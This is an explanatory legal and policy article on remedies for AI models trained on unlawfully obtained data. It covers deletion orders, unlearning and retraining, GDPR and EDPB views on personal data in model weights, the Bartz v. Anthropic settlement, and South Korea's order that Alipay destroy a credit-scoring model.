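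Under the test that Wilf-Townsend proposes, a court would normally order deletion if the unlawful data accounts for most of the model's value. If it doesn't, the judge would consider how culpable the developer was, how much harm the model is still doing and whether a milder order would work. The analogy is with a building that extends a little way onto a neighbour's land. American courts usually let it stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder made an honest mistake, and the neighbour gets money instead. A developer that bought a dataset from a supplier who vouched for it resembles the honest builder, while one that knowingly downloaded pirated books does not. (European data protection law has a proportionality requirement of its own.)

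Deletion also gives the victims nothing directly. If the authors in the example won a deletion order, they could sell the developer permission to keep the model, and it should be willing to pay up to $200 million. A regulator can't easily sell that permission, since it would be taking money to let a company go on profiting from a violation.

The loss may also fall on the wrong people, as Christina Lee, another law professor, argues in a forthcoming article, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. According to Kaminski's Jotwell review, Lee thinks regulators have been using one name for two remedies. One responds to unlawful data collection, and the other removes a model whose use is harming people, as the FTC did with Rite Aid. Lee compares the second to a product recall.

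Deleting a model can hurt businesses that built products on it rather than the wrongdoer, and there may be many of them. If a court made the shops in C delete their copy of the model, they would lose a working security system, while the company in B would keep the money they had paid for it. Product recalls offer a useful alternative because they can involve warnings, repairs, an end to sales, or refunds. A refund would put the cost back on the company in B, if the shops could collect it.

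### Repairing the model instead

The most thorough repair is to retrain from scratch without the disputed items and replace the old model wherever it is in use. To do this, the developer must have kept the data and know which items are unlawful. The company in B deleted its photographs, so it cannot do this. Even when retraining is possible, it may cause trouble for customers. Achille, Kearns and colleagues note in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2024) that two models trained on the same data can behave differently enough to disrupt software built around the first.

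Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the expense of retraining. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training. If a source later proves unlawful, the developer returns to the last copy made before that source was used and continues training from there on clean data. If the source was first used 80% of the way through training, only the last 20% has to be repeated. This doesn't help if the developer mixed the source through the whole dataset, because then no useful clean copy exists.

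Training in separable parts requires more planning. The developer divides the data into sections, called shards, and trains a separate small model on each. When a user asks a question, the system combines the small models' answers. If one shard turns out to contain unlawful data, the developer drops or retrains only the model trained on it. Achille and colleagues report image classification experiments in which removing an item this way took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining.

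Splitting the data this way reduces accuracy, since each small model learns from less data, and running many models takes more computing. It also works badly if the unlawful data is spread across the shards. If the developer in the example had divided its text at random into twenty shards, each would contain about 5,000 of the pirated books, and all twenty models would need retraining. The developer could put every book from one doubtful source into the same shard, but a model trained on such uniform material would be weak.

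Machine unlearning changes the existing weights instead. One simple method shows the model the disputed material again and reverses the training step, moving each weight in the direction that makes the error larger:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the error on the disputed data

Training a model to unlearn the disputed items doesn't restore its earlier weights, because it has since learned from billions of other examples. If engineers push the unlearning too far, they damage abilities the model acquired from lawful data. More careful methods estimate how much the disputed items influenced each weight and subtract that estimate. According to Achille and colleagues, these estimates fail in very large networks because the training process is too complex to approximate well.

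In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested unlearning methods on language models with a benchmark called MUSE. The methods generally did not prevent leaks of private information as well as a data owner would expect, and unlearning could make the models worse at other tasks. Bogen and colleagues, who published a shorter version of their analysis at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, think better methods won't fully solve the problem because "unlearning" covers two different aims: removal, in which the disputed data no longer influences the model's weights, and suppression, in which the model no longer produces certain outputs. A law may require either one, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

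Even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and retrained the model from scratch, which is the most complete removal possible, the new model might still draw him by combining other things it had learned. A filter can block pictures of Spider-Man, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and a determined user may find a way round it. So if a person asks a company to erase her photograph, merely stopping the model from showing it does not fulfil her request.

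Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, though they think it could be useful as part of a reasonable effort. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even a perfect repair would leave the developer liable for the original copying. But a judge choosing a remedy also considers continuing harm, and a repair that prevents most of it would be a good reason not to order deletion.

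Developers could also limit the influence of any one item before a dispute arises. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that the finished model is almost indistinguishable from one trained without any particular small part of the data. Adding more noise strengthens this guarantee but makes the model worse. In 2024 Achille and colleagues described the method as untested on the largest models. Its guarantee also weakens as the disputed portion of the data grows, so it would protect the writer of one blog post much better than the writers of 100,000 books.

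If the only complaint is about outputs, a court could leave the weights unchanged and make the developer pay each time the model reproduces a protected work. This would give the developer a reason to reduce such outputs by whatever method works best. Wilf-Townsend sees a difficulty in deciding what counts as a reproduction, such as whether a text that is 90% or 80% identical to the original should trigger the fee.

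### A settlement that stopped at the files

The *Bartz* settlement is the largest example of a remedy that leaves models intact. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting arguments that $1.5 billion was too little (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train*, 2026).

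The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from those files. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic must also certify the destruction in writing. It may keep material it is legally required to preserve. The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any model.

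There may be no commercial model to delete. According to the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, Anthropic has stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. News stories, including the Associated Press report, nevertheless describe the pirated books as training material for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's statement does not cover models built for research or internal use. If the company trained such a model on the pirated books, the settlement would let it keep the weights.

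The authors gave up relatively little in exchange. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the law firms involved, explains that the deal covers only past acts and only the listed books, and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over what its models produce, for example if Claude reproduced one of the books. The judge regarded these limits as a benefit to the authors, according to the National Law Review.

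$3,000 is many times the price of a copy of a book, so a company that expected to pay it would do better to buy the books. That weakens the argument that deleting only the files always rewards the wrongdoer. But the sum was so large because the case covered hundreds of thousands of identifiable works with identifiable owners and a strong claim about piracy. There is no comparable price for each photograph the company copied of people in A. If those people can get neither meaningful compensation nor deletion, the company keeps nearly everything it gained.

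### How far does "derived from" reach?

A deletion order also has to say which models it covers. The shops in C fine-tuned the company's model, meaning they trained it a little further on specialised data to suit their own cameras. Their version began as the tainted model, so an order worded like the FTC's, covering anything developed "in whole or in part" with the data, would include it.

How much is lost by deleting a model can depend greatly on whether the unlawful data was used in the original training or in later fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tunes a lawful general model on patient records it had no right to use, it can delete its own version and go back to the original, losing only the benefit of the extra training. If the general model is the tainted one, every business that lawfully fine-tuned it has a tainted version, including businesses that could not have known. Wilf-Townsend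 leaves it to courts to work out how much of a fine-tuned model's value comes from each stage.

The question is harder when a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs. The company in B could use its model to generate pictures of people who don't exist, then train a second model on those pictures alone. Nobody in A would be in the second dataset. Achille and colleagues, who worked at Amazon's cloud computing division, propose something similar as a legitimate "clean room", in which the developer rejects any generated picture that looks too much like an original. In their trial, a flower classifier was right 52% of the time when trained on generated images and 96% of the time when trained on real ones. They expected the technique to improve.

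Whether the second model is clean depends on what was wrong with the first. If the complaint is that the first model's weights contain copies of protected pictures, a careful clean room might answer it, because the second model never sees those pictures. But the second model still benefits from the first model's unlawful training, so a clean room doesn't answer the complaint that the company saved time and money by breaking the law.

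American disgorgement law may provide a limit. Wilf-Townsend takes it from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of legal principles, under which a court should not award profits that are "unduly remote" from the wrong. Suppose the language model in the earlier example, with its 0.1% of pirated text, generates 5% of the training data for another developer's model. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.005%, and the figure for a third model trained partly on the second would be smaller still. These percentages don't measure value, but they show why "in whole or in part" needs a limit. Without one, a single pirated collection could lead to the deletion of many models built by people who never had the files.

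### Deletion after publication

If the developer has published the model's weights, even a well-drafted order can reach only some of the copies, because a court judgment generally binds only the parties to the case. For example, Wilf-Townsend writes that an order requiring Meta to delete its Llama model would not reach the millions of copies that other people hold, or the software that tens of thousands of developers have built with it.

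The order would still have some effect. The company in B would have to stop offering the file, close its website and abandon any successor built from the same weights. New customers would have to look for unofficial copies. But the people in A would need a separate case against the shops in C, and another against each further user they could find.

Wilf-Townsend thinks publication of a model's weights could count for or against deletion. A judge might refuse to order deletion because copies would remain and the claimant would gain little. But the developer made the harm worse by publishing the weights, and it seems unfair for it to benefit from that. A company that expected a lawsuit could even release its model to make deletion pointless. If the judge does refuse deletion for this reason, the damages should reflect the copies that nobody can recall.

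## Does European data protection law forbid using an unlawfully trained model?

The GDPR forbids anyone from processing personal data without a legal basis, regardless of what they have promised. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything one can do with it, including storing it. The controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, must have one of the legal bases listed in Article 6, which include consent and contracts.

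Developers who scrape the web, copying pages automatically and in bulk, can't ask everyone for consent. They usually rely on another legal basis in the GDPR, called legitimate interests. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. A developer that fails this test has trained its model unlawfully. But the GDPR doesn't apply to every developer, and it's less clear what a developer's violation means for a business that later uses the model.

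### When the GDPR covers a foreign developer

Article 3 of the GDPR covers any company that processes personal data in the course of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as an office or branch, even if its computers are elsewhere. In this respect the GDPR is much broader than copyright, which depends on where the copying happens.

European data protection law can cover a company with no establishment in the EU if it processes the data of people there in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour within the EU. To count as making an offer, the company must evidently intend to serve people in the EU, for example by taking payment in euros. Having a website that they can open is not enough.

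If B is an EU country, the GDPR applies to the face recognition company's training, even though everyone in the photographs lives in A. The regulation protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence.

If A is in the EU and B is not, the result is uncertain. The company offers nothing to the people whose pictures it copied, so a regulator would have to argue that it monitored them. The Upper Tribunal accepted a similar argument against Clearview under British law, but Clearview's customers search for the people in its database. In this example, the customers look for shoppers in C, and the people in A only supplied examples of how faces differ.

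If only C is in the EU, the GDPR doesn't cover the training, because the company has no establishment in the EU and the people whose data it collected were never there. The company may still have broken A's law. If it sells to European customers, the GDPR applies to what it does with their data, but not to its earlier treatment of people in A.

The people in A might still have some protection, because the chain of shops is established in C and the GDPR covers its processing wherever the people whose data it processes live. If the file it downloaded contains personal data about people in A, the chain is storing that data and needs its own legal basis. With hosted access the weights stay in B, so the shops could argue that the company is responsible for any personal data in them. Both cases depend heavily on whether weights can contain personal data.

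### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful. National authorities coordinate their interpretation of the GDPR through the EDPB, which answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides those authorities but does not bind courts.

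The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even though it consists only of numbers, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract it. A model fine-tuned on recordings of a particular person to imitate their voice, for example, is plainly not anonymous. Under the EDPB's test, a model that isn't meant to reveal anything about the people in its training data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant.

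To decide whether a model is anonymous, an authority has to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. The developer must support a claim of anonymity with evidence, such as records of how it limited personal data in training and how the model resisted known attacks.

In July 2026 the EDPB published a more detailed draft for consultation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could find out. This should make published weights harder to defend as anonymous than hosted ones, because anyone who downloads them can try to extract personal data. A contract that forbids extraction helps only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identifying people easier, and anonymous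 data becomes personal again if identification becomes likely enough. The GDPR could therefore start to apply to a model a few years after the shops download it.

The draft includes a test of whether information inferred from a dataset or model comes from one person's data. Here, the test would compare a model trained on all the company's photographs with one trained on the same collection without one woman's pictures. If an observer can infer something about her equally well from both models, the inference rests on what is true of people generally. If the inference works only with the first model, it depends on her photographs. The company in B can't make this comparison because it has deleted the photographs, but it could still try to show that general knowledge would support the same inference.

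The company's model was built to compare new faces, not to reproduce those in its training data, which counts in the company's favour. But developers often train such models to sort photographs by person, and during training the software keeps a list of numbers for each person. Developers usually discard these lists before release. If the company left them in the model file, the file would contain something close to a facial template for everyone the company photographed in A.

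Even without the lists, an attacker might recover some personal data from the model. The EDPB cites a 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, who reconstructed recognisable faces from a small face recognition model. Their result doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a model trained on millions of pictures, but the company would have to address the risk.

### Does the original illegality carry over?

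Suppose B is in the EU, the weights contain personal data, and the company runs the model on its own website. The EDPB does not treat this use as automatically unlawful. The authority must consider whether training and deployment serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training weighs against the company in the balancing test, partly because the people in the photographs may not expect such use. If the authority orders the company to delete their data, the company can't keep processing the same data inside the model.

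An organisation that deploys another's model is a controller in its own right if it processes the personal data in the weights, so the shops can't simply blame the company. The EDPB expects a deployer to make "an appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The deployer should check where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. A deployer that ignored a published ruling against the developer would have little excuse.

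The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a declaration that includes compliance with data protection law, but the declaration doesn't by itself establish compliance with the GDPR. A shop that asked sensible questions and received false answers would still lack a legal basis if its own balancing test failed, though an authority should take its care into account when choosing a sanction.

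The EDPB defines unlawful training as processing that breaches the GDPR's rules on lawfulness. If the GDPR never applied to the company in B, a breach of A's law falls outside that definition. The breach could still matter indirectly, because a shop that knew the photographs had been taken illegally would find it harder to argue that its interests should prevail over those of the people in them. This is an inference from the balancing test, and a much weaker basis for action than a GDPR violation by the developer.

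The EDPB's answer is firmer if the company makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, so the unlawful collection does not affect the lawfulness of using it. The shops must still handle their customers' pictures lawfully, but an authority would judge that separately. It could still penalise the company for the original collection if the GDPR covered it.

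So for the EDPB, the taint depends mainly on what the weights contain and much less on how the company made them. The company therefore keeps the head start that Utsunomiya and colleagues want the law to take away, though a fine can reduce it. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

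The shops may have a bigger problem than the training data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions, and a legitimate interest is not one of them. Spotting suspected thieves among shoppers would be hard to justify even with a lawful model. The EDPB left Article 9 out of its opinion, so its three scenarios are easier to apply if the shops use the model only for customers who have explicitly agreed to pay by face. Those customers' consent would cover their own pictures, but not the pictures of the people in A.

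### From fines to erasing the model

When authorities find an infringement, the EDPB says they can impose fines, temporarily limit processing or order erasure of the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. People can also request deletion of data that a controller has processed unlawfully, and an authority can order it without a request.

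Any order must be proportionate. Relevant factors include the risk to individuals, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. An authority may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining the model. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording does not allow for these considerations.

If 0.1% of a language model's training text was unlawful, proportionality would favour removing that text and retraining, or perhaps a fine if retraining cost too much. Proportionality protects the company in B less, because its entire dataset was unlawful and no longer exists, so an authority has fewer options short of erasing the model.

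An authority in C could instead order the shops to stop using their copy, which would not require B's cooperation. If the company had to erase data, the GDPR would normally require it to tell everyone it had disclosed that data to. The company could hardly notify strangers who had downloaded the file anonymously, and the duty does not apply where notification is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

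### Hamburg's argument that nothing personal is stored

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concluded that large language models store no personal data, so a violation during training does not affect whether using one is lawful. The developer must still train lawfully, and whoever deploys the model is responsible for the finished system's inputs and outputs.

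The argument begins with how language models handle text. Software splits the text into tokens and converts them into numbers. In the paper's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Training makes the model likely to continue "Mü" with "ller" in some contexts and with "he" in others, which forms the German word *Mühe* (effort). According to Hamburg, the weights record such patterns but no statement about Mia Müller.

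The paper contrasts these patterns with information that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which each have a targeted link to a person or to something a person owns. Hamburg also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's whole training set the way a decryption key exactly restores a file.

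The weak step in Hamburg's argument is the inference that a model contains no personal data because none of its pieces is personal data by itself. A hard disk stores a medical record as ones and zeros, none of which alone reveals anything about the patient, yet the record is personal data because a computer can reconstruct it. Hamburg is right that a model usually generates new text instead of retrieving a record, but that doesn't apply to passages the model has memorised and can repeat.

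The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection answers that extracting such passages takes disproportionate effort. Google researchers reported spending about $200 to get ChatGPT to repeat its training data. Hamburg points out that this paid for 25 million queries, but not for the researchers' time and expertise or for checking the results against nine terabytes of text. An attacker without the training data may not know whether a model's output reproduces that data or is made up. Hamburg adds that German law might prohibit some of these attacks, and the Court of Justice generally disregards illegal means of identification.

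These points about large-scale extraction are fair, but they don't show that every person's data is safe in every model. A chatbot user can sometimes obtain training data with a prompt as simple as "Who is…", according to *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's submission to a German government consultation. Researchers also attack public models constantly, and often succeed. When announcing the consultation, Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) accepted that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

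To compare the two positions, suppose the company in B, now in the EU, had copied people's posts from A instead of their photographs and trained a language model on them without a legal basis.

| Situation | Under the EDPB's opinion | On Hamburg's 2024 reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers the model itself | The illegality may carry over if the weights hold personal data | The training was unlawful, but the use is not unlawful for that reason |
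| The shops in C download the model for customer service | They must check how the company trained it | Any training violation is the company's alone |
| A woman in A asks the shops to erase her data from the weights | She may have a right to this if the weights contain her personal data | She has rights over inputs and outputs, but not over the weights |
| The company proves the model anonymous | The illegality does not carry over | The result is the same, without any need for proof |

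Hamburg and the EDPB disagree largely about whether language models can hold personal data. If Hamburg were right that they never do, the EDPB's own reasoning on anonymous models would lead to Hamburg's result. The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better because models differ in how much they memorise. It also lets a developer show that a particular model is anonymous.

Hamburg's argument is also specific to language models, and it could count against the face recognition company. A list of numbers representing one person's face has the targeted link to an individual that Hamburg says word fragments lack. If the company left those lists in the file, the weights would contain personal data even by Hamburg's test, but without them the rest of the model would look more like the general patterns Hamburg describes.

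The Hamburg commissioner may have abandoned this position. According to Pesch, two independent sources reported that the commissioner expressly gave it up at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's use of personal data for AI training. That account is second-hand but plausible, since the EDPB had by then taken the opposite view.

Part of Hamburg's practical concern still applies in Pesch's analysis, even though Pesch treats publicly available language models as containing personal data. An ordinary company that uses such a model for a particular task usually adds little to the risk that someone will identify a person from the training data. An authority should therefore focus on what the company does with the model and on any data it adds through fine-tuning. The deployer's check would then be modest for routine office use, but much more serious for a model trained on the faces of people who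 never agreed to it.

### What regulators have done since the opinion

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for consultation in July 2026, deal with the stage before a model exists. They cover private developers who scrape data themselves, hire someone to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped. In the last case, each party is normally responsible for its own processing, so a developer can't make a dataset lawful by buying it.

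Under the draft, legitimate interests can justify scraping, and its examples suggest where the limits lie. A developer would generally pass the balancing test if it used only freely accessible material that people had clearly made public themselves, respected copyright objections, limited memorisation and disclosed its sources. A company that collected voice recordings to build a voice generator could not rely on legitimate interests without extra safeguards. People also can't reasonably expect their posts to be used for AI training if the platform blocks scrapers and tells users it does not allow such use.

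The company in B is more like the voice company than the careful developer. The draft doesn't apply directly, because a face recognition model isn't generative AI, but an authority would probably reason in much the same way.

The EDPB also addresses sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident. It draws on a Court of Justice ruling on search engines, under which the ban on handling such data applies within the limits of the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A developer could benefit from this only if it collected the data incidentally, tried to keep it out, deleted what it found and prevented the model from revealing the rest. The EDPB also wants developers to consider machine unlearning in the longer term.

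The Board acknowledges that, with current technology, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) calls the draft unusually candid about this and about the possibility that developers don't know what they have collected. The difficulty of deletion makes the advice on collection more important, but that advice does little to help people whose data is already in a model. The guidelines don't address territorial scope, so they leave open what happens when a developer outside the EU has misused only foreigners' data. According to *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping*, a post on the law firm Alston & Bird's privacy blog, the guidelines still matter to businesses that use other companies' models in products for the EU market.

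Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Outside its formal inquiries, the DPC runs a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with it before they start processing data, to identify serious risks before a launch in Europe.

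In a statement on 4 December 2026, for example, the DPC (2026) said it had told several companies that their plans to train models on private emails and messages that their AI agents could read would breach the GDPR. These would have included messages from people who had never used the agents and might not have known they existed. The companies promised not to do it, and the DPC says it will take further action if necessary. The promises prevent a new source of taint in those companies' future models, which is far easier than removing it later, but they don't affect models that developers have already trained on other unlawfully obtained data.

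The ICO, which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, has also relied on commitments. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers had made or promised changes, according to DIGIT's *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers* (2026). The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They are to explain their use of personal data more clearly, make it easier to file requests and objections under data protection law, and examine more strictly whether their safeguards work. The ICO is checking whether they do so. It also conceded that current training practices are technically difficult to reconcile with British data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government.

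None of these measures required a developer to erase a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. Italy's earlier action against ChatGPT restricted the service but left the model's weights intact. There is no well-known case of an EU authority ordering a developer to erase such a model, though one may exist, since authorities don't publish every decision. The EDPB has said that authorities can order erasure if it is proportionate. An authority that tried to do this to a major chatbot's model would have to show that retraining, filtering or a fine would not be enough, and the developer would almost certainly challenge the order in court.

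## What happened when regulators ordered foreign companies to delete models or data?

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), ordered a company in Singapore to destroy a model that estimated whether users of a Korean mobile wallet had enough money to pay for their purchases. The company had built the model from the users' records without their consent. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) called the order a rare cross-border enforcement move. It is the clearest known example of a regulator telling a foreign company to delete a model because of its training data.

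### How Kakao Pay's records became Alipay's model

The wallet, Kakao Pay, let users pay for Apple subscriptions and apps. Apple sometimes bills several small purchases together, so a user's wallet may not hold enough money when the bill arrives. Apple had hired Alipay, a payment company owned by the Chinese firm Ant Group, to connect Kakao Pay to its systems and estimate this risk.

Alipay gave each user a non-sufficient funds (NSF) score from 0 to 100, as Yun (2025) explains in *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data*. Apple used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases individually or together, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*.

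According to the PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay the records of about 16 million users three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The records contained 24 types of information, including account balances, the date each user joined, and the number of payments, transfers and top-ups in the past seven days. Phone numbers and email addresses were hashed, or replaced with codes that are hard to reverse.

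In the second stage, from June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent records on all its users every day, about 40 million people in total. Alipay used them to calculate scores and update the model. Fewer than 20% of Kakao Pay's users had registered the wallet with Apple, and the records included people with Android phones. Records of people who would never buy anything from Apple couldn't help Apple bill them, but could still be used as training examples.

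South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service found the transfers during an inspection of Kakao Pay's overseas payments business between May and July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Pay Transferred Customer Information of Over 40 Million to China's Alibaba*. Kakao Pay replied that Apple required this level of fraud prevention and that Alipay was its contractor. Kim (2024), in *Kakao Pay under investigation for allegedly leaking 54 billion personal data entries*, reports that the company argued Korean credit information law does not require consent for outsourcing. Kakao Pay also said Alipay had confirmed that it didn't use the records for other purposes, such as marketing.

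The central legal question became whether this was outsourcing. A company that outsources a task remains in charge of the data, but it normally needs its users' consent to give their data to a third party for that party's own purposes. The supervisory service read all nine contracts between Kakao Pay and Alipay and found nothing that entrusted Alipay with calculating the score, according to the Korean news site Bizhankook. The PIPC concluded that Alipay was working for Apple, so in its view Kakao Pay had given its users' data to Apple, through Alipay, without their consent.

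### Fines for two companies and a destruction order for the third

The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million). It fined Apple 2.4 billion won ($1.68 million) for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data abroad, plus a small sum for a related failure. It did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model. The PIPC said Alipay had built the model from unlawfully transferred data and that destroying it would address the root cause of the violations.

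Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of 'Personal Information'* reports that, in setting Kakao Pay's fine, officials weighed the fact that the data had gone only to Alipay and Apple, which both had some control over it, against the large amount Kakao Pay had sent with little review. The article describes the model that regulators ordered deleted as the one that scored Kakao Pay's users.

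Alipay could keep any models it had built for other wallets, and this narrow scope made the order easier to justify than an order to delete a chatbot's model would be. The PIPC treated Kakao Pay's records as the basis of the whole model, so it did not have to decide what to do about a model with only 0.1% unlawful training data.

The order probably did little harm to Alipay. The daily transfers had stopped in May 2024, eight months earlier, and a model that relies on a user's balance and past week of activity is of little use without fresh records. Alipay is therefore more likely to have complied, but the case is weaker evidence of whether a company would give up a model that still earned it money.

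### What the Seoul court decided

Kakao Pay sued to overturn its penalties, and the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against it on 11 June 2026. Sung (2026) reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* that the judges found users had consented to identification, authentication and bill settlement, but not to having their information sent abroad or to the calculation of the score. The judges also noted that Kakao Pay had sent data on people who did not use Apple's services.

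Kakao Pay could also argue that Apple received only a score, not the records. The court held that the 24 types of information and the score were separate concepts but in substance the same information, according to a Korean newspaper report by 박 (2026), *카카오페이 판결 후폭풍*. It also found that the benefit of the score went to Apple. A company therefore can't avoid the consent rule by having someone else turn its customers' records into a score for the final recipient.

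The judgment does not settle whether a model's weights contain personal data, a question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagreed. The PIPC's order didn't depend on the answer, because the PIPC objected to how Alipay had built the model. In this respect the order resembles the FTC's deletion orders more than the European approach. The court did not rule on the destruction order either, since Kakao Pay was challenging only the measures against itself. There is no public sign that Alipay contested its order.

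Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June 2026, as 손 (2026) reports in *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"*. It still maintains that it owned the data and that Alipay was its contractor. Kang (2026) reports in *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized* that the appeal was pending in July. If Kakao Pay wins, the legal basis for the order against Alipay will look much weaker, because the PIPC based that order on its finding that the same transfer was unlawful, but the ruling can't restore a model that Alipay has already destroyed.

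South Korea's financial regulator also ordered Kakao Pay to pay about 13 billion won over the same transfers, more than twice the PIPC's fine, according to *KakaoPay hit with fresh $8.9m penalty in South Korea* (Lee, 2026). Police are investigating the company for possible violations of credit information law.

Korean financial companies worry that the ruling could affect the ordinary practice of sending bank transactions to an outside firm that detects fraud or develops AI models. The risk is greatest if the outside firm uses its own algorithm and keeps what the algorithm learns. This concern seems reasonable, but under the court's reasoning, a bank will be safer if the outside firm works only for it, the bank receives the benefit, and its customers have agreed to the purpose.

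### Did Alipay destroy the model?

There is no public confirmation that Alipay destroyed the model. The PIPC checks compliance with its own orders, and in December 2025 it announced results for 108 corrective measures that were due in the first half of that year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reports that companies had carried out 103 of them or submitted plans to do so. It describes changes by Meta, several insurers and two universities, but doesn't mention Alipay.

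An order from January 2025 was probably due in time to be among the 108. Even if it was, Alipay could be one of the 103 without having deleted anything, because a plan was enough to count. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission announced Worldcoin's implementation of corrective orders following inspections* (2026) summarises the PIPC's next check, which covered orders from the second half of 2025.

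It is also unclear how the PIPC would verify deletion on computers outside Korea. It could ask Alipay for a statement or technical records, but Korean officials have no general right to search a company's servers in Singapore. They could more easily check that Kakao Pay had stopped sending data. Ending the transfers would at least prevent Alipay from using the old model on current customers.

### What gave South Korea leverage

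Kakao Pay is a Korean company, so the PIPC could fine it and order it to change its practices. Apple sells to Koreans and has a lot to lose in the country. Without their cooperation, Alipay had neither Kakao Pay's records, which it needed to calculate the scores, nor Apple as a customer for them.

Ant Group, which owns Alipay, was also Kakao Pay's second-largest shareholder in August 2024, with a 32% stake, according to KED Global. If it kept that stake, it indirectly bore almost a third of the PIPC's fine, or about 1.9 billion won, although the PIPC never fined Alipay itself. The business relationship continued after the order, and in September 2025 Alipay+ (2025), a payment network under Ant International, announced that it was helping Kakao Pay offer contactless payments abroad.

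No official has said that these interests influenced Alipay. But Alipay probably had more to lose than gain by defying the PIPC, since it would have risked a valuable Korean partnership to keep a model with little remaining use.

### The case as evidence in a trade dispute

The Alipay case came up again in Washington in January 2026, in a dispute over Coupang, a large online retailer in South Korea with an American parent. Korean authorities were investigating Coupang over a data breach. Two of its American investors asked the US Trade Representative to retaliate under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs and other restrictions.

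Greenoaks and Altimeter's *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) cites Kakao Pay as evidence that South Korea is lenient with Korean and Chinese-linked companies. The investors contrast Kakao Pay's deliberate transfer of 54 billion records with what they describe as a limited breach at Coupang. They argue that Kakao Pay received only about $15 million in combined fines and a formal warning to its chief executive. Their exhibits include the press reports by Kim and Yun.

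The comparison leaves out important facts from those exhibits. Yun reports that the PIPC ordered Alipay to destroy its model and fined Apple, an American company, less than half as much as Kakao Pay. Kim reports a police investigation of Kakao Pay's current and former chief executives. The $15 million figure also appears to include an unrelated fine of 15.1 billion won on the parent company, Kakao, for a leak of chat users' data.

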